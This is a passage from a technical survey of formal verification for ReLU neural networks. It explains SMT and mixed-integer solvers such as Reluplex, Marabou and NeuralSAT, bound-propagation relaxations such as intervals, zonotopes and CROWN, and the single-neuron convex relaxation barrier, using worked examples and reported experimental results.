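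Fast methods for bounding the outputs therefore can't give this kind of guarantee unless P = NP. They may give tight bounds on many networks, but on some the bounds must be arbitrarily loose relative to the true maximum.

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is also NP-hard with one hidden layer, and approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard with two. The constant limits how fast the outputs can change as the input changes, so these results affect the version of global robustness that limits changes in the scores without using labels.

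### Worst cases and trained networks

If P and NP differ, every complete verifier takes more than polynomial time on some networks. But trained networks aren't built by translating logical formulas, as the networks in the hardness proof are, so NP-completeness doesn't settle how hard they usually are to verify. Similarly, 3-SAT is NP-complete, yet solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with huge numbers of variables, though they fail on some much smaller ones.

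*Reluplex* gave early evidence that verification can be practical despite being NP-hard. It checked properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which were about ten times as large as the networks that earlier methods could analyse. The solver splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many splits are unnecessary. Manino and colleagues report that current verifiers can handle more than a million neurons for some properties, such as robustness to small input changes.

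A million neurons can be manageable where 300 are difficult because the cost depends on how many neurons can switch within the region. The altered version of the running example, with the narrow spike, has six hidden neurons. Counting the ones that are not stable on three boxes gives:

| Input box | Neurons that are not stable | Linear programs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] × [0, 1] | 4 | 16 |
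| [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5] | 1 | 2 |
| [0.3, 0.5] × [0, 0.2] | 0 | 1 |

The weights are identical in all three rows. Even 16 is an overestimate for the first box, where only eight patterns occur because the three neurons of the spike switch in a fixed order as x1 grows. Robustness requirements usually concern tiny regions around an image, which probably explains much of the success in verifying them on large networks. Widening the region makes more neurons switch, and verifying the same network can become intractable.

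Experiments on a trained network also show that parameter count doesn't reliably predict verification time. In the activity-recognition experiments by Athavale and colleagues, one version of global robustness took seconds to prove, while a stricter version timed out on the same network with the same permitted input change. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stable neurons.

A verifier also has to determine which neurons are stable. Beyond the first hidden layer, this means solving a separate reachability problem for each neuron to determine whether its pre-activation can be positive somewhere in the region and whether it can be negative. Solving these problems exactly for every neuron could take as much computation as the original query. Verifiers therefore use bounds that are quick to compute, but may still have to consider two cases for a stable neuron if its bounds are too loose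 to prove that it is stable.

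## Exact checking with SMT and mixed-integer solvers

If we fix the state of every neuron, a linear program can answer the counterexample query. Exact checking takes a lot of computation because there are so many combinations of states. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers and mixed-integer solvers search these combinations without listing them all. An SMT solver represents whether a neuron is active with a true-or-false variable, while a mixed-integer solver uses a variable that must be 0 or 1. With exact arithmetic and enough time, both methods are complete.

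### Boolean search with a linear solver

General-purpose SMT solvers such as Z3 follow a scheme called DPLL(T). DPLL is a search method from the early 1960s for formulas with only true-or-false variables, and its name comes from the initials of Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The T stands for a theory, here linear real arithmetic. The solver assigns a Boolean variable to each inequality in the formula and then, as Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer explain in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), repeats four steps:

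1. Decide: pick an open variable and guess whether it is true.
2. Propagate: work out which other variables this guess settles. If "A or B" must hold and A is false, B must be true.
3. Check: pass the inequalities chosen so far to a theory solver, which looks for numbers that satisfy them all.
4. Backtrack: if there are no such numbers, undo a guess and try the opposite.

The search returns "satisfiable" when every variable has a value and all the constraints hold, or "unsatisfiable" when it reaches a conflict and has no guess left to undo.

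For linear arithmetic, the theory solver usually runs the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It stores a set of equations, along with a lower bound, an upper bound and a current value for each variable. Each equation expresses one dependent variable in terms of free ones. If a dependent variable is out of bounds, the solver sets it to the bound it violated and makes it free, while a free variable from the same equation becomes dependent. This swap is called a pivot. It can push other variables out of bounds, so the solver fixes those next. If no free variable in the equation can move within its own bounds to bring the dependent variable closer to the bound it violated, the constraints contradict each other.

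In the running example, the query for the label requirement is to find a point in the box [0, 1] × [0, 1] with score 1 of at least 1.25. Each hidden neuron adds an "or" between its inactive and active cases, and simplex can't use the constraints of either case until the search chooses one. Suppose the search has chosen the inactive case for h1 and the active case for h2. Score 1 is then x2 − h3. Nothing connects h3 to x2 yet, so x2 = 1 and h3 = −0.25 give a score of 1.25. No ReLU can output −0.25, but the solver doesn't rule out this value until it also chooses a case for h3.

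In a network with hundreds of neurons, the solver may have to fix a large share of them as active or inactive before simplex can rule out any combination. According to *Reluplex*, solvers come close to the worst case of 2^N linear programs for N ReLU neurons in practice too, which limits the approach to very small networks. Dedicated tools from before 2017 handled networks such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

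### Reluplex: repair first, split later

The solver Reluplex, whose name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", avoids the "or" for as long as it can. It gives each neuron two variables, z for the pre-activation and h for the output, and stores h = ReLU(z) as a special kind of constraint. Simplex already lets variables violate their bounds temporarily. Reluplex also lets pairs of variables violate the ReLU constraint temporarily, and then proceeds as follows:

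1. Bring every variable within its bounds by pivoting, as in ordinary simplex.
2. Look for a neuron with h ≠ ReLU(z). If there is none, the current values are a counterexample.
3. Repair the neuron by changing h to ReLU(z) or, if h is not negative, z to h. If both variables are dependent, pivot first so that one of them is free to change. Then return to step 1.
4. If the same neuron has used up five such repairs, split the query into one branch with z ≤ 0 and another with z ≥ 0.

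The threshold of five came from experiments. Any finite threshold guarantees that the search ends if simplex uses a suitable pivot rule, because the solver can repair each neuron only a limited number of times before splitting it.

On the box, x2 is never negative, so h2 = x2 and h3 = 0, and only h1 can switch. The query therefore comes down to two equations,

z1 = x1 − x2 and s1 = h1 + x2,

with x1, x2 and h1 between 0 and 1, z1 between −1 and 1, and s1 at least 1.25. One possible run starts with every value at 0:

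| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | s1 | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | s1 is below 1.25 |
| Raise s1, using h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | h1 is above 1 |
| Lower h1, using x2 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | h1 should be 0 |
| Repair h1 | 0 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | x2 and z1 are out of bounds |
| Lower x2, using h1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | h1 should be 0 |
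| Repair z1, using x1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | x1 is above 1 |
| Lower x1, using x2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | h1 should be 0.25 |

The third row satisfies every linear constraint, but it isn't a run of the network, because h1 is 1 where ReLU would give 0. Each repair then breaks a bound, and restoring the bound breaks the ReLU constraint again. More repairs can't help, because the two equations imply h1 − z1 = s1 − x1 and h1 = s1 − x2. Both right-hand sides are at least 0.25, so h1 can never equal z1 or 0, the only values ReLU allows.

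After the fifth repair, Reluplex splits on h1. The score s1 equals x2 when h1 is inactive and x1 when h1 is active. Neither x1 nor x2 can exceed 1, so both branches contradict s1 ≥ 1.25, which proves the label requirement.

Reluplex could have avoided even this split by tightening bounds, which means substituting the known bounds of the free variables into an equation to get new bounds on the dependent variable. From h1 = s1 − x2 it obtains h1 ≥ 0.25, and since an inactive neuron outputs 0, h1 must be active. In the experiments, after splitting on about 10% of the neurons, the solver could often settle all the others this way.

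Repairs are more useful when a counterexample exists. In the worked example in *Reluplex*, the network has two hidden neurons and the task is to find an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5. The solver finds the input 0.5 with one repair, three pivots and no split.

When bounds contradict each other after several nested splits, Reluplex checks which split caused the contradiction. If it has made eight splits and the contradiction already follows from the fifth, it can undo the last three at once instead of trying the other side of each.

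### The 2017 experiment on ACAS Xu

Reluplex was tested on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, whose weights take up less than 3 megabytes in total. The networks were candidates to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters between aircraft.

The Reluplex paper first compared its method with general solvers on eight simple queries about two arbitrarily chosen networks. Each solver had four hours per query to determine whether an output could reach a given constant.

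| Solver | Queries solved, out of 8 | Time for each solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Part of Reluplex's lead over the first four solvers in the table comes from its arithmetic. Those solvers calculated with exact fractions, while Reluplex used ordinary floating-point numbers, which the researchers considered at least ten times faster but which weakened the guarantee. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, was quick when it needed no case splits and timed out whenever it did. All eight queries had a solution, so the comparison tested how well the solvers find counterexamples, but not how well they prove that none exist.

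The main experiment did include proofs. It covered ten properties, some for a single network and others for most or all of the 45:

| Property | Outcome | Time, without timeouts | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | proven for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | proven for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours | 372,903 |
| 3 | proven for 42 networks | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| 4 | proven for 42 networks | 3.5 hours | 23,940 |
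| 5, 6, 9, 10 | each proven for its one network | 89 hours in total | 922,932 |
| 7 | timeout on its one network | – | – |
| 8 | violated by its one network | 11 hours | 116,697 |

Computing all the answers took about ten days. For each property, the maximum depth of nested splits, averaged across the networks tested, was at most 69, although each network has 300 neurons.

Property 2 required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The 35 networks that violated it strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the requirement was too strict and the networks were not at fault. The counterexample to property 8, however, revealed a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the network was due for retraining.

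The researchers also checked whether one network's advisory stays the same near five chosen points. At one of these points, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by 0.01 and about four hours when it could change by 0.1.

These times are of historical interest only. VNN-COMP now allows at most six hours for its 186 ACAS Xu problems combined, less than a tenth of the time Reluplex spent on property 1.

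### Planet, Marabou and NeuralSAT

Ruediger Ehlers published another solver, Planet, in the same year. It combines a Boolean search with linear programming and gives the linear solver inequalities for neurons whose state is still undecided, such as h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. These inequalities would rule out the value h3 = −0.25 in the earlier example from the start. Duong and colleagues group Planet with Reluplex because both leave a neuron's cases to the theory solver and split only on demand.

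Marabou succeeded Reluplex in 2019, and version 2.0 followed in 2024. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, describe Marabou as Reluplex plus a preliminary step that uses a fast relaxation to bound all neurons and often answers the query without splitting.

The basic loop has also become simpler. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the verifier passes all the linear constraints to a linear programming solver. If the constraints have no solution, the requirement holds. If the solver finds a solution that also satisfies every ReLU, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier splits on a neuron and calls the solver again for each branch.

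Each neuron also gets a third variable, e = h − z, which is never negative. The inactive branch then adds z ≤ 0 and h ≤ 0, while the active branch adds z ≥ 0 and e ≤ 0. Splitting therefore changes bounds instead of adding equations, which makes the solver faster in practice. In the running query, e1 equals s1 − x1, so e1 is at least 0.25 and the active branch fails immediately. The inactive branch fails because h1 is at least 0.25.

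The verifier can also propagate bounds backwards through a neuron. If h is at most 5 and z is at most 7, it can lower the upper bound on z to 5, because any larger z would make h larger than 5. These deductions may show that other neurons are stable, which reduces the number of splits needed.

NeuralSAT, the solver in *A DPLL(T) Framework*, returns to the original scheme, with a Boolean variable for each neuron's state. Its developers argue that splitting on demand gave up learning from contradictions, a technique that had made Boolean solvers successful. When a set of guesses fails, such a solver works out which of them caused the failure and adds a condition, called a conflict clause, that rules out this combination everywhere in the search.

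The altered running example, with its narrow spike, shows how this helps. Call the three extra neurons g1, g2 and g3. They switch on when x1 passes 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58. Suppose the solver has guessed that h1 is active, g1 is inactive and g3 is active. The last two guesses require x1 ≤ 0.52 and x1 ≥ 0.58, which is impossible whatever h1 does. The solver therefore learns the clause

g1 is active or g3 is inactive.

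The clause lets the solver infer, without any arithmetic, that g3 is inactive as soon as it guesses that g1 is inactive. Otherwise, the solver could reach the same contradiction again after changing its guess about h1. Similar clauses for g1 and g2 and for g2 and g3 reduce the eight combinations of the three neurons' states to four. A clause needs to be short to be useful. If this one included the guess about h1, it would not apply in the half of the search where h1 has the opposite state.

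NeuralSAT's theory solver combines linear programming with bound propagation, which carries bounds through the network layer by layer. Duong and colleagues illustrate this on a network with two hidden neurons, whose output should never exceed 0. Initially, the solver can only show that the output is at most 1. It then guesses that the second neuron is inactive, which lowers the bound to −1. A counterexample needs an output above 0, so the solver rules this case out and learns the clause "the second neuron is active". With that neuron active, the output bound is 0.5, but the new bounds also show that the first neuron must be active. With both states fixed, the linear solver finds that the remaining constraints contradict each other, which completes the proof after a single guess.

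NeuralSAT also restarts its search occasionally, discarding its guesses but keeping the clauses it has learned. In its developers' tests, clause learning with restarts let it solve 53% more problems on one difficult benchmark. The developers also report that it clearly outperforms Marabou, which doesn't learn clauses, but the two solvers differ in other ways too.

### One binary variable per unstable neuron

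A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. To express a neuron in this form, we need bounds l and u on its pre-activation, which come from a quick calculation before the search starts. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron is stable and a single equation describes it. If l < 0 < u, the encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

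- h ≥ z
- h ≥ 0
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

With a = 1, the first and last inequalities force h = z, and the second then requires z ≥ 0, so the neuron is active. With a = 0, the second and third force h = 0, and the first then requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. In each case, the remaining inequality always holds if l and u are correct.

For h1 on the box, l = −1 and u = 1. Since h2 = x2 and h3 = 0, the complete problem is to maximise h1 + x2 subject to

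- h1 ≥ x1 − x2 and h1 ≥ 0;
- h1 ≤ a and h1 ≤ x1 − x2 + 1 − a;
- x1 and x2 are between 0 and 1, and a is 0 or 1.

A solver such as Gurobi first lets the binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. Adding the two upper limits on h1 gives 2·h1 ≤ x1 − x2 + 1, so score 1 is at most (x1 + x2 + 1)/2. This bound reaches 1.5 at (1, 1) with a = 0.5, which is too high to prove either requirement. The solver then tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately. Both give a maximum of 1, which proves the label requirement and the output bound. Unlike a yes-or-no query, the optimisation also returns the exact maximum.

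Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, prove what happens to a general neuron when a can take fractional values. The limit u·a rises with a, while z − l·(1 − a) falls, so h can be largest where the two meet. That happens at a = (z − l)/(u − l), where

h = u·(z − l)/(u − l).

This upper limit, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z together form a triangle around the graph of ReLU. Wider bounds produce a larger triangle. If we know only that z1 lies between −10 and 10, h1 can be as high as 5 at the point (1, 1), and the first bound on score 1 is 6 instead of 1.5. The final answer is still 1, since a must eventually be 0 or 1. But in a network with many unstable neurons, the solver can reject fewer branches early if the first bounds are weak. Tight bounds can also show that a neuron is stable, which removes its binary variable.

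Bounds that are too narrow are much worse than bounds that are too wide. With u = 0.5, the encoding would exclude every point where x1 − x2 exceeds 0.5, including (1, 0). The solver would miss any counterexample among those points and could report a false requirement as proven.

Even with valid bounds, a mixed-integer solver can run out of time on a fairly small network. Liao and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier with five hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Attacks had shown that at most 90% of the images could be robust. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per image, the full mixed-integer encoding proved robustness for 40% of the images and Marabou 2.0 for 28%, and both averaged more than 6,000 seconds. The researchers also ran a branch-and-bound verifier on an image classifier with over 100,000 ReLU neurons, and it settled every image, taking about 2 seconds on average. Its developers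 had trained that network to be easy to verify, which left it with an accuracy of only 29%.

### Fewer binary variables

Recent work tries to reduce the number of binary variables. *SART* (peer-reviewed, April 2026) starts from the identity ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2. Maximising a sum in which |z| has a positive weight requires a binary variable, but minimising it does not, for the same reason that one linear program can minimise an output whose later weights are all nonnegative.

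In the running example, h1 has a positive weight in score 1. Finding the smallest value of score 1 on the box therefore requires no binary variable, while finding the largest requires one. Both of our requirements set an upper limit on score 1, so checking either one requires the binary variable.

The method works only for the last hidden layer. Xu and colleagues claim that it halves the number of binary variables there, but they count across two problems, one for the lower bound of an output and one for the upper bound. Each neuron needs a binary variable in only one of the two. If a requirement involves only one bound, the method can remove anywhere from none to all of that layer's binary variables, depending on the signs of the weights.

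Their paper also contains a theorem that no complete encoding can use fewer binary variables unless P = NP. This can't be true of every network. On the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], all three neurons of the running example are unstable, and the method uses two binary variables to maximise score 1, one for h1 and one for h2. But h2 − h3 always equals x2, so the problem is to maximise h1 + x2, which takes only one binary variable. P ≠ NP also doesn't imply such a strict limit, because a search with half as many binary variables would still be exponential.

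Xu and colleagues measured modest gains over a standard encoding. On ten small, fully connected networks, with 100 images each and a limit of 2,000 seconds, their encoding solved 1 to 6 more images per network and reduced the average time, counting timeouts, by 1.8% to 23.5%. On seven hard cases with a longer limit, it reduced the time by 21% to 61%. The standard encoding printed in the paper replaces both bounds with the larger of |l| and |u|. This makes the triangle much bigger when |l| and |u| differ a lot, so a baseline with separate bounds might have done better.

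Xu and colleagues also built a complete verifier, LayerABS, that applies the encoding layer by layer. It treats each layer as if it were the last, computes tighter bounds for its neurons and passes them to the next layer. LayerABS had far fewer timeouts than Marabou and the branch-and-bound verifier β-CROWN. Replacing the new encoding with the standard one raised LayerABS's average time only slightly, so most of its advantage comes from the tighter bounds. The comparison with β-CROWN also needs caution, because β-CROWN reported no violations, even on a network where the other verifiers found 11 to 13.

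Liao and colleagues reduce the computation further by giving up completeness. They assign binary variables to only a few important neurons and use the triangle relaxation for the rest. To choose the neurons, they solve one linear program and use its solution to estimate how much encoding each neuron exactly would improve the bound. They prove that this estimate is never too low, so a neuron with a low estimate can be relaxed with little effect on the bound. The method needs about a sixth as many binary variables as an earlier selection rule to reach the same accuracy.

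The Hybrid MILP verifier first runs a branch-and-bound tool for a short time to solve the easy cases. For the others, it solves many small mixed-integer programs to tighten the bounds neuron by neuron. On six networks that were not trained to be easy to verify, the branch-and-bound tool alone left 20% to 58% of the images undecided with a limit of 2,000 seconds. Hybrid MILP reduced this to between 8% and 15%, taking an average of 46 to 417 seconds per image. The largest of these networks has more than 16,000 ReLU neurons. A proof from the partial encoding is as valid as one from the full encoding, but if the partial encoding fails to give a proof, the requirement may still hold.

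## Bounding the outputs by relaxation

The partial encodings in the last section keep a few binary variables and relax the other neurons. A verifier can also relax every unstable neuron, without splitting cases. It computes a set that contains every output the network can produce on the region, and usually some that it can't. If the whole set meets the requirement, so does the network. Otherwise the verifier returns "unknown". These sound but incomplete methods differ in how closely the set fits the network's true outputs and how long it takes to compute.

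### Intervals

Interval arithmetic, or interval bound propagation, keeps a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes each interval by its centre μ and its radius r. An affine layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

new μ = Wμ + b and new r = |W| r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. For ReLU, it is enough to apply the function to both ends of the interval, because ReLU never decreases. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

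On the box [0, 1] × [0, 1], both inputs have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, so the pre-activation of h1 has centre 0 and radius 1. On this box, h2 = x2 and h3 = 0, so adding the upper bounds gives score 1 ≤ 2, the loose bound from the first section. The intervals don't record that h1 and h2 both depend on x2.

The same thing happens with a single input. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, which is at most 1 for x between −1 and 1. Intervals allow both neurons to output 1 at once, so they give a bound of 2.

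When the requirement concerns a label, bounding the margin between scores directly, rather than bounding each score separately, avoids part of this loss. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) does this by merging the subtraction of the scores into the last layer's weights.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of what the values have in common. It writes every value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. The inputs of the running example become

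x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e2.

Affine layers cause no loss, since x1 − x2 is simply 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2. For an unstable neuron, the method encloses ReLU between two parallel lines and adds a new unknown for the position between them. With z1 between −1 and 1, the lines for h1 are 0.5·z1 and 0.5·z1 + 0.5, so

h1 = 0.25 + 0.25·e1 − 0.25·e2 + 0.25·e3.

Adding h2 = x2 gives

s1 = 0.75 + 0.25·e1 + 0.25·e2 + 0.25·e3,

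which lies between 0 and 1.5. The bound is better than 2 because e2 has opposite signs in h1 and h2 and partly cancels. However, the formula for h1 alone allows values down to −0.5, which no ReLU can output and which intervals would have excluded. Two of the tools that Kaulen and colleagues describe, CORA and PyRAT, rely mainly on zonotopes.

### Linear bounds carried backwards

The two lines don't have to be parallel. DeepPoly and CROWN, two methods that turned out to be mathematically identical, use the following bounds for a neuron whose pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0:

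α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · z − lu/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), so its slope is u/(u − l) and its intercept is −lu/(u − l). ReLU is convex, so it never rises above this line between those points. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α that can be any number from 0 to 1. It never rises above ReLU, because α·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Stable neurons need no such lines because they are already affine. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which introduced CROWN, treats the earlier method Fast-Lin, which uses parallel lines, as a special case.

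To find an upper bound on an output, the verifier starts from the formula for that output and works back towards the inputs:

1. Replace each unstable neuron by its upper line if its coefficient is positive, and by its lower line if the coefficient is negative.
2. Replace each pre-activation by its formula in terms of the previous layer.
3. Repeat until only the inputs are left, then set each input to whichever end of its range makes the result largest.

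For a lower bound, the two lines in step 1 change places. In the running example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is h1 ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.5. This gives

s1 = h1 + x2 ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5,

which is largest at (1, 1), where it equals 1.5. That proves a requirement such as "score 1 is at most 1.6", which intervals could not prove. It proves neither of the two running requirements, whose limits are 1 and 1.25, although both are true.

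The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier has to bound the hidden neurons before it can bound the output. Intervals give exact bounds for the first hidden layer when the input region is a box. For later layers, the verifier treats each pre-activation as an output and works backwards. Each layer needs a pass through all the layers before it, so the work grows roughly with the square of the depth. The resulting bounds can be tighter than intervals. Suppose a deeper network has a neuron with the pre-activation s1 − 1.6. Intervals give an upper bound of 0.4, which leaves the neuron unstable, but the linear relaxation lowers the bound to −0.1, which shows that the neuron is always inactive.

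### The triangle and the linear program

A verifier can keep both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, together with the upper line, instead of choosing one lower line. These three inequalities define the triangle from the previous section, which is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u. A linear program can then maximise the output over all the triangles at once.

On the box, this doesn't improve the bound. The program returns 1.5 at (1, 1), just as the mixed-integer encoding did while its binary variable could still take fractional values. The real network has h1 = 0 at that point, but the triangle also allows h1 = 0.5, because any convex set that contains both ends of the graph also contains the straight line between them.

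The choice of lower slope can't help here either, since h1 has a positive coefficient and only its upper line matters. It does matter on the larger box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], where all three neurons are unstable. The coefficient of h3 is negative, so its lower line −α·x2 enters the bound:

s1 ≤ [0.5(x1 − x2) + 1] + [0.5·x2 + 0.5] + α·x2 = 0.5·x1 + α·x2 + 1.5.

The maximum over the box is 2 + α. With α = 0 the bound is 2, and with α = 1 it is 3, which is no better than the interval bound.

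| Method | Upper bound on [0, 1] × [0, 1] | Upper bound on [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 3 |
| Zonotope | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Linear bounds, best slopes | 1.5 | 2 |
| Linear program with triangles | 1.5 | 2 |
| True maximum | 1 | 1 |

### Optimising the slopes by gradient

DeepPoly and CROWN normally set α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. This means α is 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 if it is smaller. For h3 on the larger box, u equals −l, so the rule doesn't settle the choice, even though one value is much better.

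α-CROWN, the method of Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, adjusts the slopes in the same way that training adjusts weights. It computes how the bound changes with each slope, moves all the slopes a little in the direction that tightens the bound, and repeats. In the example, the bound 2 + α rises with α, so the method lowers α until it reaches 0. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so the search may stop at any time without endangering soundness.

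If l and u are fixed for every neuron, the best slopes give exactly the same bound as the linear program, as in the table. Xu and colleagues found that optimising the slopes can give a tighter bound than the linear program if it also improves l and u. We can see this by adding a fourth neuron, ReLU(s1 − 2), to the running example on the larger box. If all slopes start at 1, the computed limits on its pre-activation are −4 and 1. With these limits fixed, a linear program can only show that the neuron outputs at most 0.8. Optimising the slope of h3 lowers the upper limit from 1 to 0, which proves that the neuron never switches on. The linear program can't adjust l and u itself, because they would become variables and the upper line would contain products and quotients of variables. Solving a separate linear program for every hidden neuron would also find the better limit, but a large network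 would require a huge number of them.

The method suits graphics processors because its backward pass, like network training, consists of matrix multiplications. Existing training software also computes the derivatives. Xu and colleagues report that finding a bound this way can be one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program, whose usual algorithms are hard to run in parallel. The speed is especially useful once a verifier splits the problem into subregions. One processor can bound tens of thousands of them at a time, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). The tool α,β-CROWN still builds on this method in the 2026 competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, it also passes the tightened bounds to a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks.

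### The single-neuron barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that no method that relaxes a ReLU network one neuron at a time can produce a tighter bound than the linear program with triangles, when that program also computes the best l and u for every hidden neuron. This limit applies to intervals, zonotopes, DeepPoly, CROWN and α-CROWN. Some verifiers instead solve a dual problem, which replaces constraints with penalties for violating them. Salman and colleagues proved that this approach can't produce a tighter bound either, even when it starts from the exact network rather than a relaxation.

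To find out whether the limit was high enough for practical purposes, so that verifiers only needed to get closer to it, the researchers computed it exactly on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time in total. The table shows their results for three networks that recognise handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The error counts every test image that the network misclassifies, either unchanged or after some permitted change. The permitted change is 0.03 per pixel for the first network and 0.1 for the other two.

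| Training | True error, from a mixed-integer solver | Bound from the best linear program | Bound from fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.4% to 48.7% | at most 65.7% | at most 75.9% |
| Against attacks | 16.3% to 34.4% | at most 61.6% | at most 71.3% |
| For verifiability | 14.5% | at most 17.2% | at most 18.3% |

The true error has a range in the first two rows because the mixed-integer solver often reached its limit of one hour per image. The best linear program still overstated the second network's error by at least 27 percentage points, and fast linear bounds were only about 10 points worse, so better algorithms for the same relaxation could gain little. In a second test on digits, with ten images per network, the largest change that the relaxations could prove harmless was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change with which an attack succeeded, except for networks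 trained for verifiability. These numbers date from 2019 and come from small networks, but the mathematical limit still applies.

Computing the same function with a different network doesn't remove the relaxation error. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved that any ReLU network computing the larger of two numbers has a box on which the triangle relaxation is inexact. Their proof uses a small patch around a point on the diagonal x1 = x2, where each neuron either switches exactly on the diagonal or doesn't switch at all. On this patch, the relaxation is no tighter for the network than for the formula x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). For that formula on the unit box, the relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. The failure is surprising because the function is monotone, so running the network once at (1, 1) gives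 its exact maximum over the unit box.

Functions of a single input are easier to bound exactly. For the absolute value on [−1, 1], the upper lines are 0.5·x + 0.5 and −0.5·x + 0.5, which add up to 1, the function's maximum. Baader and colleagues show that every convex piecewise linear function of one input has a network that DeepPoly or the triangle can bound exactly. Functions that only rise or only fall have networks that intervals can bound exactly, but no network for the absolute value gives exact intervals on every input range.

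### Relaxing neurons together

One more inequality is enough to prove both running requirements:

h1 ≤ 1 − x2.

The inequality h1 + x2 ≤ 1 holds everywhere on the box. If h1 is active, it equals x1 − x2, so the sum is x1, which is at most 1. If h1 is inactive, it is 0, so the sum is x2, which is also at most 1. Since s1 = h1 + x2, the inequality gives s1 ≤ 1, the exact maximum. The triangle relaxation can't express this inequality because it relates h1 only to its own pre-activation x1 − x2, not to x2 alone.

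*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses the same function and box to compare ways of finding such inequalities. An early method, k-ReLU, relaxes up to k unstable neurons jointly. Here h1 is the only unstable neuron, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation and returns 1.5. The paper's own variant also considers the pre-activations of stable neurons, including x2, and finds the missing inequality. Repeating the step gives an exact bound for the maximum of any number of inputs.

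*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes the barrier while still treating neurons one by one. It relates a neuron's output to all of the neuron's inputs instead of to their weighted sum. For h1 these inputs are x1 and x2, so the method can produce the inequality above. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm that uses some inequalities of this kind beat the best result possible under the barrier.

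Cutting planes, or cuts, are inequalities that hold for every real run of the network but exclude some impossible values. A neuron can have far too many to list, so a verifier has to choose the useful ones. α,β-CROWN includes two methods for using cuts, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and combines them with splitting.

Another way past the barrier is to use squares and products of the variables. The conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h·(h − z) = 0 describe ReLU exactly. A semidefinite program replaces each product with a new variable and requires the matrix of all products to be positive semidefinite, which constrains many neurons jointly. *(DNN)^2* (2026) describes such programs as a middle ground between linear programs and exact methods. They can be tighter than linear programs but take more computation, and the paper develops algorithms to apply a particularly tight version to larger problems.

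### What no convex relaxation can do

Relaxing more neurons together doesn't lead to a complete method. Mao and colleagues prove this first for relaxations that treat each layer perfectly but handle the layers one after another. In their example, the first hidden layer has two neurons, u1 and u2. For inputs in the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], at most one of them can be large. The pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) are possible, but whenever both are positive, their sum is at most 1. The rest of the network computes

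|u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|,

which is never less than 1 on the pairs that can occur. But a convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint (1, 1), where the expression is 0. The best lower bound is therefore at most 0, and a true requirement such as "the output is at least 0.5" remains unproven. Multiplying the last weights by a constant makes the error as large as one likes.

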